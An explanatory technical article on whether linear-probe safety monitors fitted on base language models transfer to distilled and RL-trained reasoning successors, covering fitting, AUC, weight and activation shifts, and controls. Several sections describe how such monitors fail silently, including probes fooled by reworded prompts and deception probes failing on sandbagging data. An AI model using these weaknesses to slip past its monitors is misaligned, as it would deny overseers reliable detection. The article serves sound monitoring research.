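# Transfer of Linear Probes from Base Models to Reasoning-Trained Models

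## What a linear probe reads and what reasoning training changes

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text, such as the truth of a statement or the harmfulness of a request, from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. Developers start from a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and train it further into a chat model or a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. A probe fitted on the base model may or may not still work on the resulting model.

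### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The vector at a given layer and token is called an activation. *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) probed open models, including Llama-3-8B, for concepts such as ambition and envy. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, and each vector holds 4,096 numbers.

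Each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network (MLP), which transforms the vector at each token separately. Neither module overwrites the vector. Both add to it, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the sum as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ and h′_ℓ is the vector once attention has made its addition. This running sum is the residual stream, and most of the probes in this literature take their input from it.

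Fitting a probe therefore requires picking a layer and a token. The last token is a common choice because attention can bring information from the whole text into it. Abdelwahab and colleagues found that their probes did well at every layer of Llama-3-8B but scored close to chance on the raw token vectors that enter the first layer. This is expected, since the last token's raw vector contains no information about the tokens before it.

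The usual justification for expecting such a simple classifier to work is the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and the further an activation lies along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues call this a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and list representations that do not fit it.

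The residual stream has no preferred axes. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get the same computation, so nothing in the architecture fixes where the direction for "harmful" lies, and there is no reason to expect two separately trained models to share it. A successor, meaning a model made by further training a base model, starts from that model's weights, and this is the main reason to expect a probe to transfer. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) cites a 2024 Anthropic result consistent with this, in which directions for detecting deliberately backdoored models transferred among models built on the same base but not across bases.

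### Fitting a probe

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), where they used it to follow how separable the classes become from one layer of a network to the next. The recipe has changed little. One collects labelled texts, runs them through the model, records an activation x for each, and fits a weight vector w and an offset b so that the score

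w·x + b

comes out high for positive examples and low for negative ones. For Llama-3-8B that means 4,096 weights and one offset. The points that score exactly zero form a flat boundary through the space, and the score is the signed distance from that boundary multiplied by the length of w. If an activation moves at right angles to w, its score does not change at all, however far it goes.

Logistic regression is the standard way to choose w and b. It converts the score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so a score of 0 gives 50% and a score of 2 gives about 88%. It then adjusts w and b to make the true labels as probable as possible. With thousands of weights and a few hundred examples, many different boundaries separate the training data perfectly, so practitioners penalise large weights. They also usually rescale each coordinate to zero mean and unit variance first. *Probing and Steering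 for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does both, with settings copied from an earlier deception probe. The rescaling is part of the probe, and Tsatsos reuses the base model's means and standard deviations when applying its probe to a successor.

The alternative, the difference-of-means direction, needs no optimisation. It sets w to the average activation of the positive examples minus the average activation of the negative examples. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) call a probe built on this direction a mass-mean probe and explain why the direction can differ from the one logistic regression finds.

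A two-dimensional version of Marks and Tegmark's argument shows how difference of means and logistic regression can find different directions. Let truth lie along (1, 0), and let an unrelated feature lie along (1, 1) and vary at random. True statements then sit at (1, 0) plus a random multiple of (1, 1), and false statements at (−1, 0) plus a random multiple of (1, 1). The random part averages out, so the difference of means is (2, 0), exactly along the truth direction. But a probe with weights (1, −1) cancels the unrelated feature, giving every true statement a score of 1 and every false one a score of −1. If the unrelated feature varies a lot, logistic regression will settle near (1, −1), which classifies better but points 45 degrees away from truth. In their experiments on true and false statements, Marks and Tegmark found the two methods about equally accurate, but the difference-of-means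 direction had more causal influence on the model's output. A comparison of directions between two models should therefore use the same fitting method for both.

A good probe score shows only that the information can be read linearly from the activations. Barez and colleagues stress that later layers may never use that information, and that a probe can succeed by detecting something merely correlated with the concept. On some datasets, a classifier given only the words of the input does as well as the probe.

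### Measuring a probe with AUC

Most of the studies report AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose a probe scores three harmful requests 2.1, 0.9 and −0.4, and two harmless requests 0.3 and −1.5. Of the six possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless request, the harmful one scores higher in all but one (−0.4 against 0.3), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

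Subtracting 1 from every score changes neither the ranking nor the AUC. But a filter that flags everything above zero caught two of the three harmful requests before the shift, with one false alarm, and catches only one after it. AUC does not detect this kind of shift, which further training of a model can easily produce.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) counts a fall of 0.05 in AUC as a big drop and treats any probe with an AUC below 0.70 as no longer usable. These thresholds are conventions, though Duan set them before running the full experiment.

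### From base model to reasoning model

Instruction tuning turns a base model into a chat model. The developer first uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example instructions and responses, and then usually adjusts the model towards answers that people prefer. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) separates these stages by comparing a base model with an SFT-only model and with the final "instruct" model. Instruct models need not be reasoning models, but much of the evidence on probe transfer comes from them.

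Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. *Tülu 3* (2024), an open recipe for post-training, introduced the name. Its method adapts reinforcement learning from human feedback by replacing the learned model of human preferences with a checking function.

A common algorithm for this training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's reward counts only relative to the group's average. In the version described in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and any other gets 0. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four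 is correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the correct answer more likely and those of the others less likely. A group that is all correct or all wrong gives no such signal. Clipping limits the credit a single update can receive, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference model. The reward in this version depends only on whether the answer is correct, so any change in the model's representation of, say, harmful requests is a side effect.

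In distillation, a stronger model writes out solutions with their reasoning, and the developer fine-tunes a smaller base model on that text instead of training it by trial and error. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models this way from Qwen and Llama base models, using about 800,000 samples. Tsatsos notes that the process included no reinforcement-learning stage.

Real pipelines mix these methods. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, DeepSeek produced R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to a base model with rule-based rewards. R1, as DeepSeek describes it in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), went through supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand starter examples, reinforcement learning, more supervised fine-tuning, and a second round of reinforcement learning that also covered helpfulness and harmlessness. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human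 Feedback* (2025) describes many more rounds for the leading commercial models, whose developers have not published the details. Because reasoning models are trained in such different ways, a probe result on a distilled model may not apply to one trained by reinforcement learning.

Distillation can move activations much further than reinforcement learning alone. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos gave the same prompts to base models and to checkpoints trained from them by reinforcement learning alone. The average cosine similarity between their activations (1 means the vectors point the same way) was 0.9998 or higher. For the distilled models, it ranged from 0.79 to 0.96. Tsatsos dropped the reinforcement-learning checkpoints from the main study, reasoning that a model that has barely changed cannot test whether a probe survives change. These checkpoints came from one family of small open releases,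 so the result doesn't show what heavier reinforcement learning does.

### Preserved, moved or lost

Two probes are enough to sort most cases. The first, a frozen probe, is fitted on the base model and applied unchanged to the reasoning-trained model. The second is fitted on the reasoning-trained model's own activations and shows how well a linear probe can perform on that model.

If the base model's frozen probe classifies the later model's activations about as well as the later model's own probe, and the two models' directions for the concept agree, the concept is preserved. Truthfulness in instruction-tuned models fits this pattern. On statements about which country a city is in, Du and colleagues found that a probe from base Llama-3.1-8B classified the instruct model's activations with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 94.7% for the instruct model's own probe.

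If the frozen probe fails but the model's own probe succeeds, the concept has moved and is still linearly readable along another direction or with another threshold. Duan saw this after light fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The frozen probe's AUC fell by 0.05 or more in 43% of cases, and probes refitted on the updated model recovered most of the loss. Duan's starting models were already instruction-tuned, so this is evidence about later updates to a chat model rather than the step from a base model to a reasoning model.

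The concept is lost at a given layer when even a probe trained on the reasoning-trained model itself does no better than chance. This is the hardest outcome to establish because the information may survive at another layer or in a non-linear form. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding from low probe accuracy that a model does not encode a property.

These outcomes overlap. A direction can turn by 30 degrees while the frozen probe loses almost no performance, as Tsatsos found for harmful requests in distilled models. A probe can also keep ranking examples correctly when its original threshold no longer works.

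### Who needs the answer

Whether probes transfer matters most immediately to developers and auditors who use them as safety monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which describes monitoring Google's models for misuse, explains that probes add little compute because the model computes its activations anyway. Refitting a probe for every release takes more work, since someone has to run labelled prompts through the new model, extract the activations and validate the result. This makes it tempting to keep the old probe, but a probe that has stopped working still returns a score for every input, with no error message. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary probes on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, lost roughly 0.08 to 0.10 of AUC after a small amount of fine-tuning on refusals.

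Interpretability researchers also want these measurements because an analysis of the base model remains useful for the models built on it if post-training mostly adds to what the base model had already learned. Du and colleagues found some evidence that post-training does this. Representations of factual knowledge taken from the base model still worked when they inserted them into the instruct model, while the reverse often failed, which suggests that post-training had built new representations alongside the old ones. But the base model's direction for refusal had little in common with the instruct model's and mostly failed to steer the instruct model.

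## Choosing the base model and its reasoning-trained successor

A transfer test needs a base model and a successor trained from it, and the choice of successor largely determines what the result can mean. If training barely changed the model, almost any probe will transfer. A distilled successor tests whether the probe survives distillation rather than reinforcement learning. Distilled pairs are easier to find. According to a DeepSeek report that Tsatsos cites, a small model may end up weaker after reinforcement learning alone than after distillation, which helps explain why developers of small reasoning models usually distil.

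### Checkpoints that had barely changed

Tsatsos encountered the unchanged-successor problem in the preliminary run described earlier, which covered four base models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. The run paired each with a distilled successor and with a checkpoint from SimpleRL-Zoo, a 2025 collection of open models further trained with reinforcement learning alone. All the models read the same requests from XSTest, a test set in which harmless and harmful requests share alarming words.

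The average cosine between the reinforcement-learning checkpoints' activations and those of their base models was at least 0.9998, which is an angle of about one degree at most. For the distilled models it was 0.79 to 0.96, or roughly 38 to 16 degrees. The reinforcement-learning checkpoints were also close to their base models on the other measures. The relative distance between the two models' activations was 0.006 to 0.018, the directions separating harmful from harmless requests had a cosine of at least 0.999, and the frozen probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002.

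Tsatsos does not treat the 0.002 as evidence that probes survive reinforcement learning, because training had changed the models so little, and writes that the checkpoints provide no evidence about reinforcement learning in general. SimpleRL-Zoo contains three releases for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and Tsatsos did not note which one the run used. The result does suggest that someone monitoring one of these particular checkpoints could probably have kept the old probe.

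Other reinforcement-learning checkpoints may or may not be this close to their base models, and most of the evidence comes from comparing weights.

### How far training moves the weights

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights changed by no more than 10⁻⁵, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. Most of the starting models had already had supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a cleaner comparison because DeepSeek trained it directly from a base model, and 86.0% of its weights stayed within the same threshold after more than 8,000 training steps.

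The changed weights were spread fairly evenly across the layers. A probe at a middle layer reads the sum of what the earlier layers add, so there is no obvious layer where the changes wouldn't affect it. The percentages count how many weights changed but not by how much.

Part of this stability comes from the way developers store weights. The common bfloat16 format keeps 7 bits of precision after the leading one, so the gap between neighbouring storable numbers grows with the size of the number. Near 0.01 the gap is about 6 × 10⁻⁵. If each training step moves a weight by 3 × 10⁻⁶, it takes about ten steps in the same direction before the rounded, stored value changes. The training software keeps a more precise copy in which the small steps accumulate. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) identifies the learning rate, which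 sets the size of each step, as the main factor in how many stored weights change. In its experiments with GRPO, learning rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶ made training unstable, so developers using reinforcement learning tend to stay in the range where most steps leave the stored weights unchanged.

Rounding also makes it harder to count unchanged weights. Near 0.001, storable numbers are about 8 × 10⁻⁶ apart, which is less than the 10⁻⁵ tolerance, so a weight there can move to the next storable value and still count as unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) used a rule that adjusts for the size of each weight and found that 0.6% to 18.8% of weights stayed the same under supervised fine-tuning, compared with 36% to 92% under reinforcement learning. The lowest reinforcement learning figure came from NV-ProRL-v2, which was trained from DeepSeek's distilled Qwen-1.5B and kept only 36.3% of its weights.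 This makes it a much better candidate for testing a probe than a checkpoint that kept 90% of them.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the training text. In on-policy reinforcement learning, a model trains on answers it has just written, to which it already assigns high probability, so a small adjustment is enough. To check this, they looked at supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers, which left 91.2% of the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B unchanged. They also looked at Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and which they class as reinforcement learning. DPO left under 8% unchanged when the pairs came from outside the model's usual output. Removing the penalty that keeps a model near its reference version made almost no difference (68.8% unchanged without it, 69.8% with it). The source of the training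 text is therefore a better guide to how much a successor has changed than the name of the method. Distillation is the extreme case, because another model writes all of the text.

Longer training reduces the stability, though less than one might expect. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the unchanged share fell and then leveled off near 80% during a run of PRIME, a reinforcement-learning method that also rewards intermediate steps. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports a gradual fall during training in models of 1 and 4 billion parameters with PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm.

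### The size of the update, and its single strongest direction

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, measured the distance that weights travelled. They subtracted the starting model's weight matrices from the successor's and averaged the norms (sizes) of the differences:

| Training | Average update norm |
|---|---|
| Distillation on another model's text | 21.24 |
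| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.75 |
| Distillation on the model's own outputs | 1.46 |
| DPO | 0.79 |
| Reinforcement learning (DAPO, a relative of GRPO) | 0.01 |

The 21.24 comes from DeepSeek's distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which also appears in one of Tsatsos's pairs. The exact ratios should be treated with some caution because the rows do not all share a starting model, and because the gap between reinforcement learning and the supervised methods is one to two orders of magnitude in the paper's text but about three in these averages. The ordering still fits the explanation based on whose text a model trains on, since distillation moved the weights much less when the student learned from its own outputs.

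Cai and colleagues then tested how much of the reinforcement learning update was necessary. Any matrix of weight changes ΔW can be written as a sum of pieces σ·u·vᵀ, where u and v are unit vectors and σ is the strength of the piece. They kept only the strongest piece from each matrix, scaled it up to the norm of the full update, added it to the starting model and tested the result on mathematics problems. For DAPO, the patched model matched the fully trained one. For supervised fine-tuning, it reached 2.5% of the fully trained model's accuracy, and for distillation, 1.5%.

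Those last two figures are so low that the patch probably damaged the model. In supervised fine-tuning, the strongest piece made up 7.7% of the update's norm, so rescaling enlarged it about thirteenfold, and the update was already large. Damage is a less likely explanation for the DAPO result, because a damaged model would not have matched the trained one.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that the updates have more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. This is compatible with one direction accounting for the gain in mathematics, because rank counts every independent direction in which a matrix changes, however small the change.

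The rank-one result suggests that reinforcement learning could greatly improve a model's mathematics without affecting a probe for an unrelated concept. If the updated matrix writes into the residual stream, a change of σ·u·vᵀ adds σ(v·x)·u to its output for an input x. The size of the addition depends on the input, but it always points along u. The score of a probe with weights w therefore shifts by σ(v·x)(w·u), which is zero if u is orthogonal to w. The argument is weaker for a whole model, because each layer has its own u and later layers transform whatever earlier ones add. The strongest component also held only 19.3% of the norm of the DAPO update, and the rest can still move activations even if it does nothing for mathematics. Cai and colleagues tested problem-solving and fitted no probes.

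### How far training moves the activations

Small weight changes do not guarantee small activation changes, so Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, measured hidden states, the activations at each layer. They trained three successors to Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics questions. They trained one with GRPO, rewarding correct final answers, and the other two with supervised fine-tuning on solutions from a larger Qwen3 model. That model wrote one set of solutions in its "thinking" mode and the other in its "no-think" mode.

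To measure the shift, they reduced the activations at each layer to their two main axes of variation with principal component analysis (PCA), averaged the coordinates over prompts and over layers, and took the distance between the base model's average point and the successor's:

| Successor of Qwen3-14B-Base | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 |
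| Supervised, thinking solutions | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
| Supervised, no-think solutions | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 |
| Developer's released Qwen3-14B, no-think mode | 40.4 | 13.9 | 129.8 |

On mathematics the GRPO model moved less than half as far as the supervised models, even though its score on the MATH500 benchmark rose from 60.4% to 87.8%, the highest of the three. On non-reasoning tasks, such as answering questions in conversation or following formatting instructions, it moved almost as far as the supervised model trained on thinking solutions (36.9 against 38.2). Safety probes are mostly used on text like this, so the comparison on mathematics may understate the effect of reinforcement learning on them. The measure is crude because two axes cannot capture thousands of dimensions and averaging over layers lets opposite shifts cancel. In the last row, a commercial pipeline moved a model further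 than any of these controlled runs did.

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, using about 47,000 mathematics problems, but looked at individual features instead of overall distance. They trained a crosscoder, a network that learns one shared dictionary of features from the middle-layer activations of two models. Each feature has one vector for the base model and one for the successor. Its score is the length of the successor's vector divided by the sum of both lengths, so a feature with length 4 in the successor and 1 in the base model scores 0.8. A feature equally strong in both models scores 0.5, one found only in the successor scores near 1, and one found only in the base model scores near 0.

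Most features were near 0.5 under both kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning produced many features above 0.8 and a fair number near 0, so it added some features and dropped others. Reinforcement learning produced few in either range. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern when they started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is already a chat model.

A score of 0.5 is limited evidence for probe transfer because it compares only lengths. A feature that kept its length but rotated by 40 degrees would still count as shared, yet a frozen probe along the old direction would lose part of its signal. At least one GRPO checkpoint shows a large rotation.

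Differences in learning rate make both this comparison and the weight norms harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for supervised fine-tuning and 10⁻⁶ for reinforcement learning, a fiftyfold difference, and Cai and colleagues used rates ten times apart. These settings resemble common practice, since reinforcement learning often becomes unstable at higher rates. But the experiments cannot separate the effect of the training method from that of the learning rate, and a heavier reinforcement-learning run might leave a model much further from its base than these runs did.

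### Checking a pair before fitting a probe

A successor's name may not show which checkpoint it was trained from, so this needs to be confirmed. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, for example, comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Comparing it with the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B would mix the effect of distillation with the difference between the two base models. Tsatsos checked each distilled pair against the "Base Model" column of DeepSeek's model card. The pairs below come from Cai and colleagues, Mukherjee and colleagues, and *The Path Not Taken*.

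| Starting model | Successor | Training in between |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distillation |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Oat-Zero | Reinforcement learning |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | Reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek-V3 base | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | NV-ProRL-v2 | Reinforcement learning after distillation |

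Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a good choice because it has both a distilled successor and one trained with reinforcement learning, so the same probe can be tested on each. For NV-ProRL-v2, the frozen probe should be trained on the distilled model if the aim is to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. If the probe were trained on the original Qwen base instead, a failure to transfer could come from either distillation or reinforcement learning.

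The experimenter should confirm that the successor's weights loaded. Some successors come as an adapter, a small file of extra weights that the software applies to the base model. If the parameter names in the file don't match the names the loading code expects, which can happen with adapters for Qwen3.6, the code may skip the adapter without an error. The experimenter then probes the base model twice and finds perfect transfer. Giving both models the same input and comparing the raw scores they assign to the next token catches this error. If the scores are identical, the adapter had no effect. Full checkpoints need the same check, at the precision their developer released, because coarser rounding can erase part of a small reinforcement-learning update.

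A study of probe transfer should measure how much the activations changed between the two models before looking at any probe result. It should use the same prompts and layers as the probe, since Huan and colleagues found very different shifts for different kinds of text. Tsatsos found that raw cosines between directions are unstable because a few coordinates with very large values dominate them, so the study should also report relative distance and a cosine on rescaled activations. No standard threshold exists for "enough" change. A pair like the SimpleRL-Zoo checkpoints, with cosines around 0.9998, is still worth reporting, but as a case where the probe had little change to withstand.

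Model pairs with intermediate checkpoints are preferable because they show whether a probe loses accuracy gradually or all at once as the model moves away from its base, whereas a single successor gives only one result. Shi and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 0.2 epochs and compared the 50 features most specific to the successor at each stage. Under supervised fine-tuning, many of the same features stayed on the list from early on. Under reinforcement learning, the lists from neighbouring checkpoints had almost nothing in common until late in training, so a probe that works halfway through a reinforcement-learning run may not work at the end. When no public series exists, a small training run in the style of Huan and colleagues, with both methods applied to one base model and one set of questions, gives a cleaner comparison than a collection of unrelated releases, provided the learning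 rates are reported and, where training stays stable, varied.

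## Training the probe and checking what it reads

After choosing a pair of models, the experimenter trains the probe on the base model alone. Tsatsos documents each step and is the main worked example here. A mistake at any step can produce a probe that looks accurate but reads the wrong thing, and testing the probe on the successor will often fail to reveal the mistake.

### Labelled data

The labels define what the probe is supposed to read. In XSTest, "unsafe" marks a request that a well-calibrated model should refuse, whether or not the model under study refuses it. The probe is therefore meant to detect a kind of request rather than the model's behaviour.

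The two classes should also differ in the concept and as little as possible in anything else. XSTest has 250 safe prompts of ten types and 200 unsafe prompts of eight types, and it pairs each safe type with an unsafe one. For example, it pairs "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?"

Most datasets have no such pairing. In HaluEval, a set of correct and made-up answers to factual questions, the correct answers were mostly a few words long and the made-up ones were full sentences, so a probe could have scored well by detecting answer length. To prevent this, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, had GPT-4o rewrite the made-up answers in the short style and dropped the cases where the rewritten answer meant the same as the correct one.

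With small datasets, a probe's score can also depend heavily on how the data is split. In an informal test of deception probes posted to an online forum, a single train-test split gave an AUC anywhere from 0.88 to 0.97 depending on the random seed, probably because the test set contained only about 17 honest dialogues. That spread of 0.09 is larger than the 0.05 that Duan counts as a big drop. Later runs used five-fold cross-validation, which tests on every dialogue once.

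### Layer

Probe accuracy varies by layer, so experimenters usually try every layer and keep the best. If they choose it by accuracy on the test prompts, the best layer's score is partly luck, because the highest of 32 noisy scores tends to be above that layer's true accuracy. Choosing the layer where the frozen probe does best on the successor is worse, because it selects for the transfer the experiment is meant to measure.

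Tsatsos chooses the layer using only training prompts. For each layer, he fits a quick difference-of-means classifier on six of the seven groups of training prompts and scores it on the seventh, repeating this until each group has been held out once. He then picks the layer with the best average score. The chosen layer was not very stable. For Qwen2.5-14B, it ranged from layer 27 to layer 45 depending on which prompts were in the training set. Repeating the analysis with one fixed layer per model family gave much the same transfer results, so the instability had little effect in this case.

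For Llama and Qwen models, the transformers library returns raw residual-stream vectors for every layer except the last, where it returns the vector after final normalisation. A sweep over all layers therefore compares two different kinds of vector.

### Token position

Many studies read the last token of the prompt. Tsatsos instead averages the last eight, which makes the result depend less on the final word or punctuation mark. Tsatsos did not test other window lengths. Averaging can also weaken a signal that appears at one token by combining it with many tokens that lack it. This may not matter much in a short request, but it can determine the result in a chain of thought with thousands of tokens.

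### Standardisation

Write μ_i and σ_i for the base model's mean and standard deviation in coordinate i over the training prompts. With the rescaling written out, the probe's score is

Σ w_i (x_i − μ_i)/σ_i + b.

A linear probe on standardized activations is equivalent to a linear probe on the raw activations with weights w_i/σ_i and a different offset, so a frozen probe has to keep its original μ_i and σ_i.

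Suppose one coordinate has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in the base model, and its mean in the successor is 7. If the experimenter standardizes with the base model's μ and σ, every score shifts by w_i, and some harmless requests may cross the threshold. Recomputing μ and σ on the successor removes the shift. That may be a sensible way to repair a probe, but it needs a batch of the successor's activations and no longer shows how the old probe would have performed.

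Reusing the base model's standardization values can also cause problems. A coordinate that hardly varied in the base model has a tiny σ_i, so its raw weight w_i/σ_i can be very large. If that coordinate starts to vary in the successor, it can dominate the score.

### Regularisation

Tsatsos has 450 prompts and between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers per prompt, so a probe could almost always fit the training data perfectly even if the labels were random. Training accuracy is therefore useless as evidence, and the result depends heavily on the penalty on large weights. Tsatsos keeps scikit-learn's default strength (C = 1, where a smaller C means a stronger penalty).

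The penalty and learning rate can greatly affect a probe's accuracy. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which multiple-choice answer DeepSeek-R1 would give. Test accuracy at the best layer was 88.0% with a weak penalty and 74.9% with one a hundred times stronger. With a learning rate a hundred times lower, accuracy was about 25.5% whatever the penalty, no better than guessing among four options. In a transfer study, training the successor's own probe that badly would make a concept look lost when the information was still there. The successor's probe therefore needs as careful a search for settings as the base model's probe, again using only training data.

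### Held-out groups

Tsatsos merges the 18 prompt types in XSTest into eight groups, each of which keeps safe prompts together with the unsafe prompts that share their alarming words. The probe trains on seven groups and is tested on the eighth, and this repeats until each group has been the test set. A random split would put prompts about killing processes in both the training and test sets, and the probe could do well by recognising that family of prompts.

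The eight scores are not independent, because any two training sets share six of their seven groups. Confidence intervals computed from the scores are therefore too narrow, by an amount that cannot be determined from one dataset. Tsatsos relies more on agreement across four model families and on a separate prompt set than on any single interval.

### Probes that word counts can match

A probe that only detects words like "bomb" will keep working on the successor model as long as the successor's activations still distinguish "bomb" from "bread", as any usable language model's will. The frozen probe's AUC on the same prompts would barely change, and the experimenter might conclude that training had preserved the model's representation of harmfulness, even though the probe had never read it.

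Tsatsos compares the probes with four text-only baselines, which are classifiers that use the prompt but no activations. Three of them count single words, pairs of words, or runs of three to five characters, and give rare items more weight than common ones. These three use the same kind of logistic regression as the probe, fitted on the same groups. The fourth uses only the prompt's length. The character baseline did best of the four. The probes beat it clearly on XSTest and by much less on an independent prompt set.

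On more typical data, a probe may do little better than a classifier that uses only the words. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the last layer of instruction-tuned Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to separate malicious prompts from ordinary ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. A naive Bayes classifier, which judges a prompt by how typical its words and short phrases are of each class, was 84% to 100% accurate, and above 95% for most dataset combinations.

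Equal scores do not prove that probes rely on the same cues, so Wang and colleagues tested which cues the probes use. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts with harmless content while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still labelled 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts malicious. When GPT-4o paraphrased the same harmless prompts into a different style, the probes correctly labelled 83% to 100% of them harmless, which shows that they had mostly learned how the malicious datasets phrase a request.

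The models probably contained the information that the probes missed. When Wang and colleagues asked three models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of them. This suggests that the training data was the main problem. The benign prompts were mostly general instructions written in a different style from the malicious ones, so a classifier could separate the two by style alone. Replacing the linear classifier with a small neural network did not help much on the harmless rewrites, and reading a different layer did not help much on unseen datasets.

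### Failure on other datasets within one model

A probe that relies on patterns specific to one dataset should fail on another, even if the model stays the same. Wang and colleagues trained probes on one malicious dataset plus ordinary instructions, then applied them to two malicious datasets not used in training. The probes detected between 0% and 43% of the malicious prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one probe's accuracy fell from 99.5% on data like its training data to 29.0% on one new dataset and 41.7% on the other.

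These numbers make the failure look somewhat worse than it is. Each new test set contained only malicious prompts, so accuracy is the share of prompts that score above the probe's threshold. A uniform drop in scores can lower that share without changing how the probe ranks prompts.

The forum test of deception probes avoided this problem by using AUC. It used three datasets of honest and deceptive responses released by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. In one the model plays a role, in another it trades on inside information, and in the third it deliberately underperforms on a test (sandbagging). The test covered five instruction-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The average AUC was 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out dialogues from the training dataset. When the probes were trained on one dataset and tested on another, the average over 30 cases was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing.

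Probes trained on role-playing did worst on sandbagging. Their AUCs ran from 0.157 to 0.273, so they usually ranked deceptive responses below honest ones. Reversing the sign would have given 0.73 to 0.84, but knowing to reverse it requires labelled examples from the new dataset. The role-playing data consists of free-form dialogue and the sandbagging data of multiple-choice answers, so the probes may have picked up on format. The small models read only responses written by a much larger model, so these results may not carry over to responses the small models write themselves.

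In a transfer study, a probe can fail equally in both models. Wang and colleagues fitted separate probes to the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. On an unseen dataset, accuracy for the base and tuned versions was 33% and 34% for Gemma-3-4B, 47% and 42% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 46% and 43% for Qwen2.5-14B. Someone who looked only at the change between versions could miss this failure. A probe should therefore pass a test on a second dataset in the base model before anyone asks whether it transfers.

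### Controls with meaningless labels

A random-label control complements the text-only baseline by testing whether the probe scores above chance when the labels carry no information. The experimenter shuffles the labels, fits the same kind of probe with the same settings, and scores it on held-out examples. The score should be at chance. If it is higher, something has leaked between the training and test sets, such as duplicate prompts. The control matters more for flexible probes, which can more easily learn the task from the data instead of reading an answer the model has already computed. Boppana and colleagues ran it on their DeepSeek-R1 probe and got 28.2%, with chance estimated at 28%.

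Zhang and colleagues ran a related control by fitting their probes to a model with random weights. Those probes scored 51% to 54% on true-or-false tasks, where chance is 50%, but 35% to 57% on one set of four-option logic problems, where chance is 25%. The probes are not purely linear, because fitting them also adjusts the model's input token vectors, and this may have let them solve part of the task themselves. Probes on the trained model scored 89% to 100% on the same problems, so most of that accuracy came from the model.

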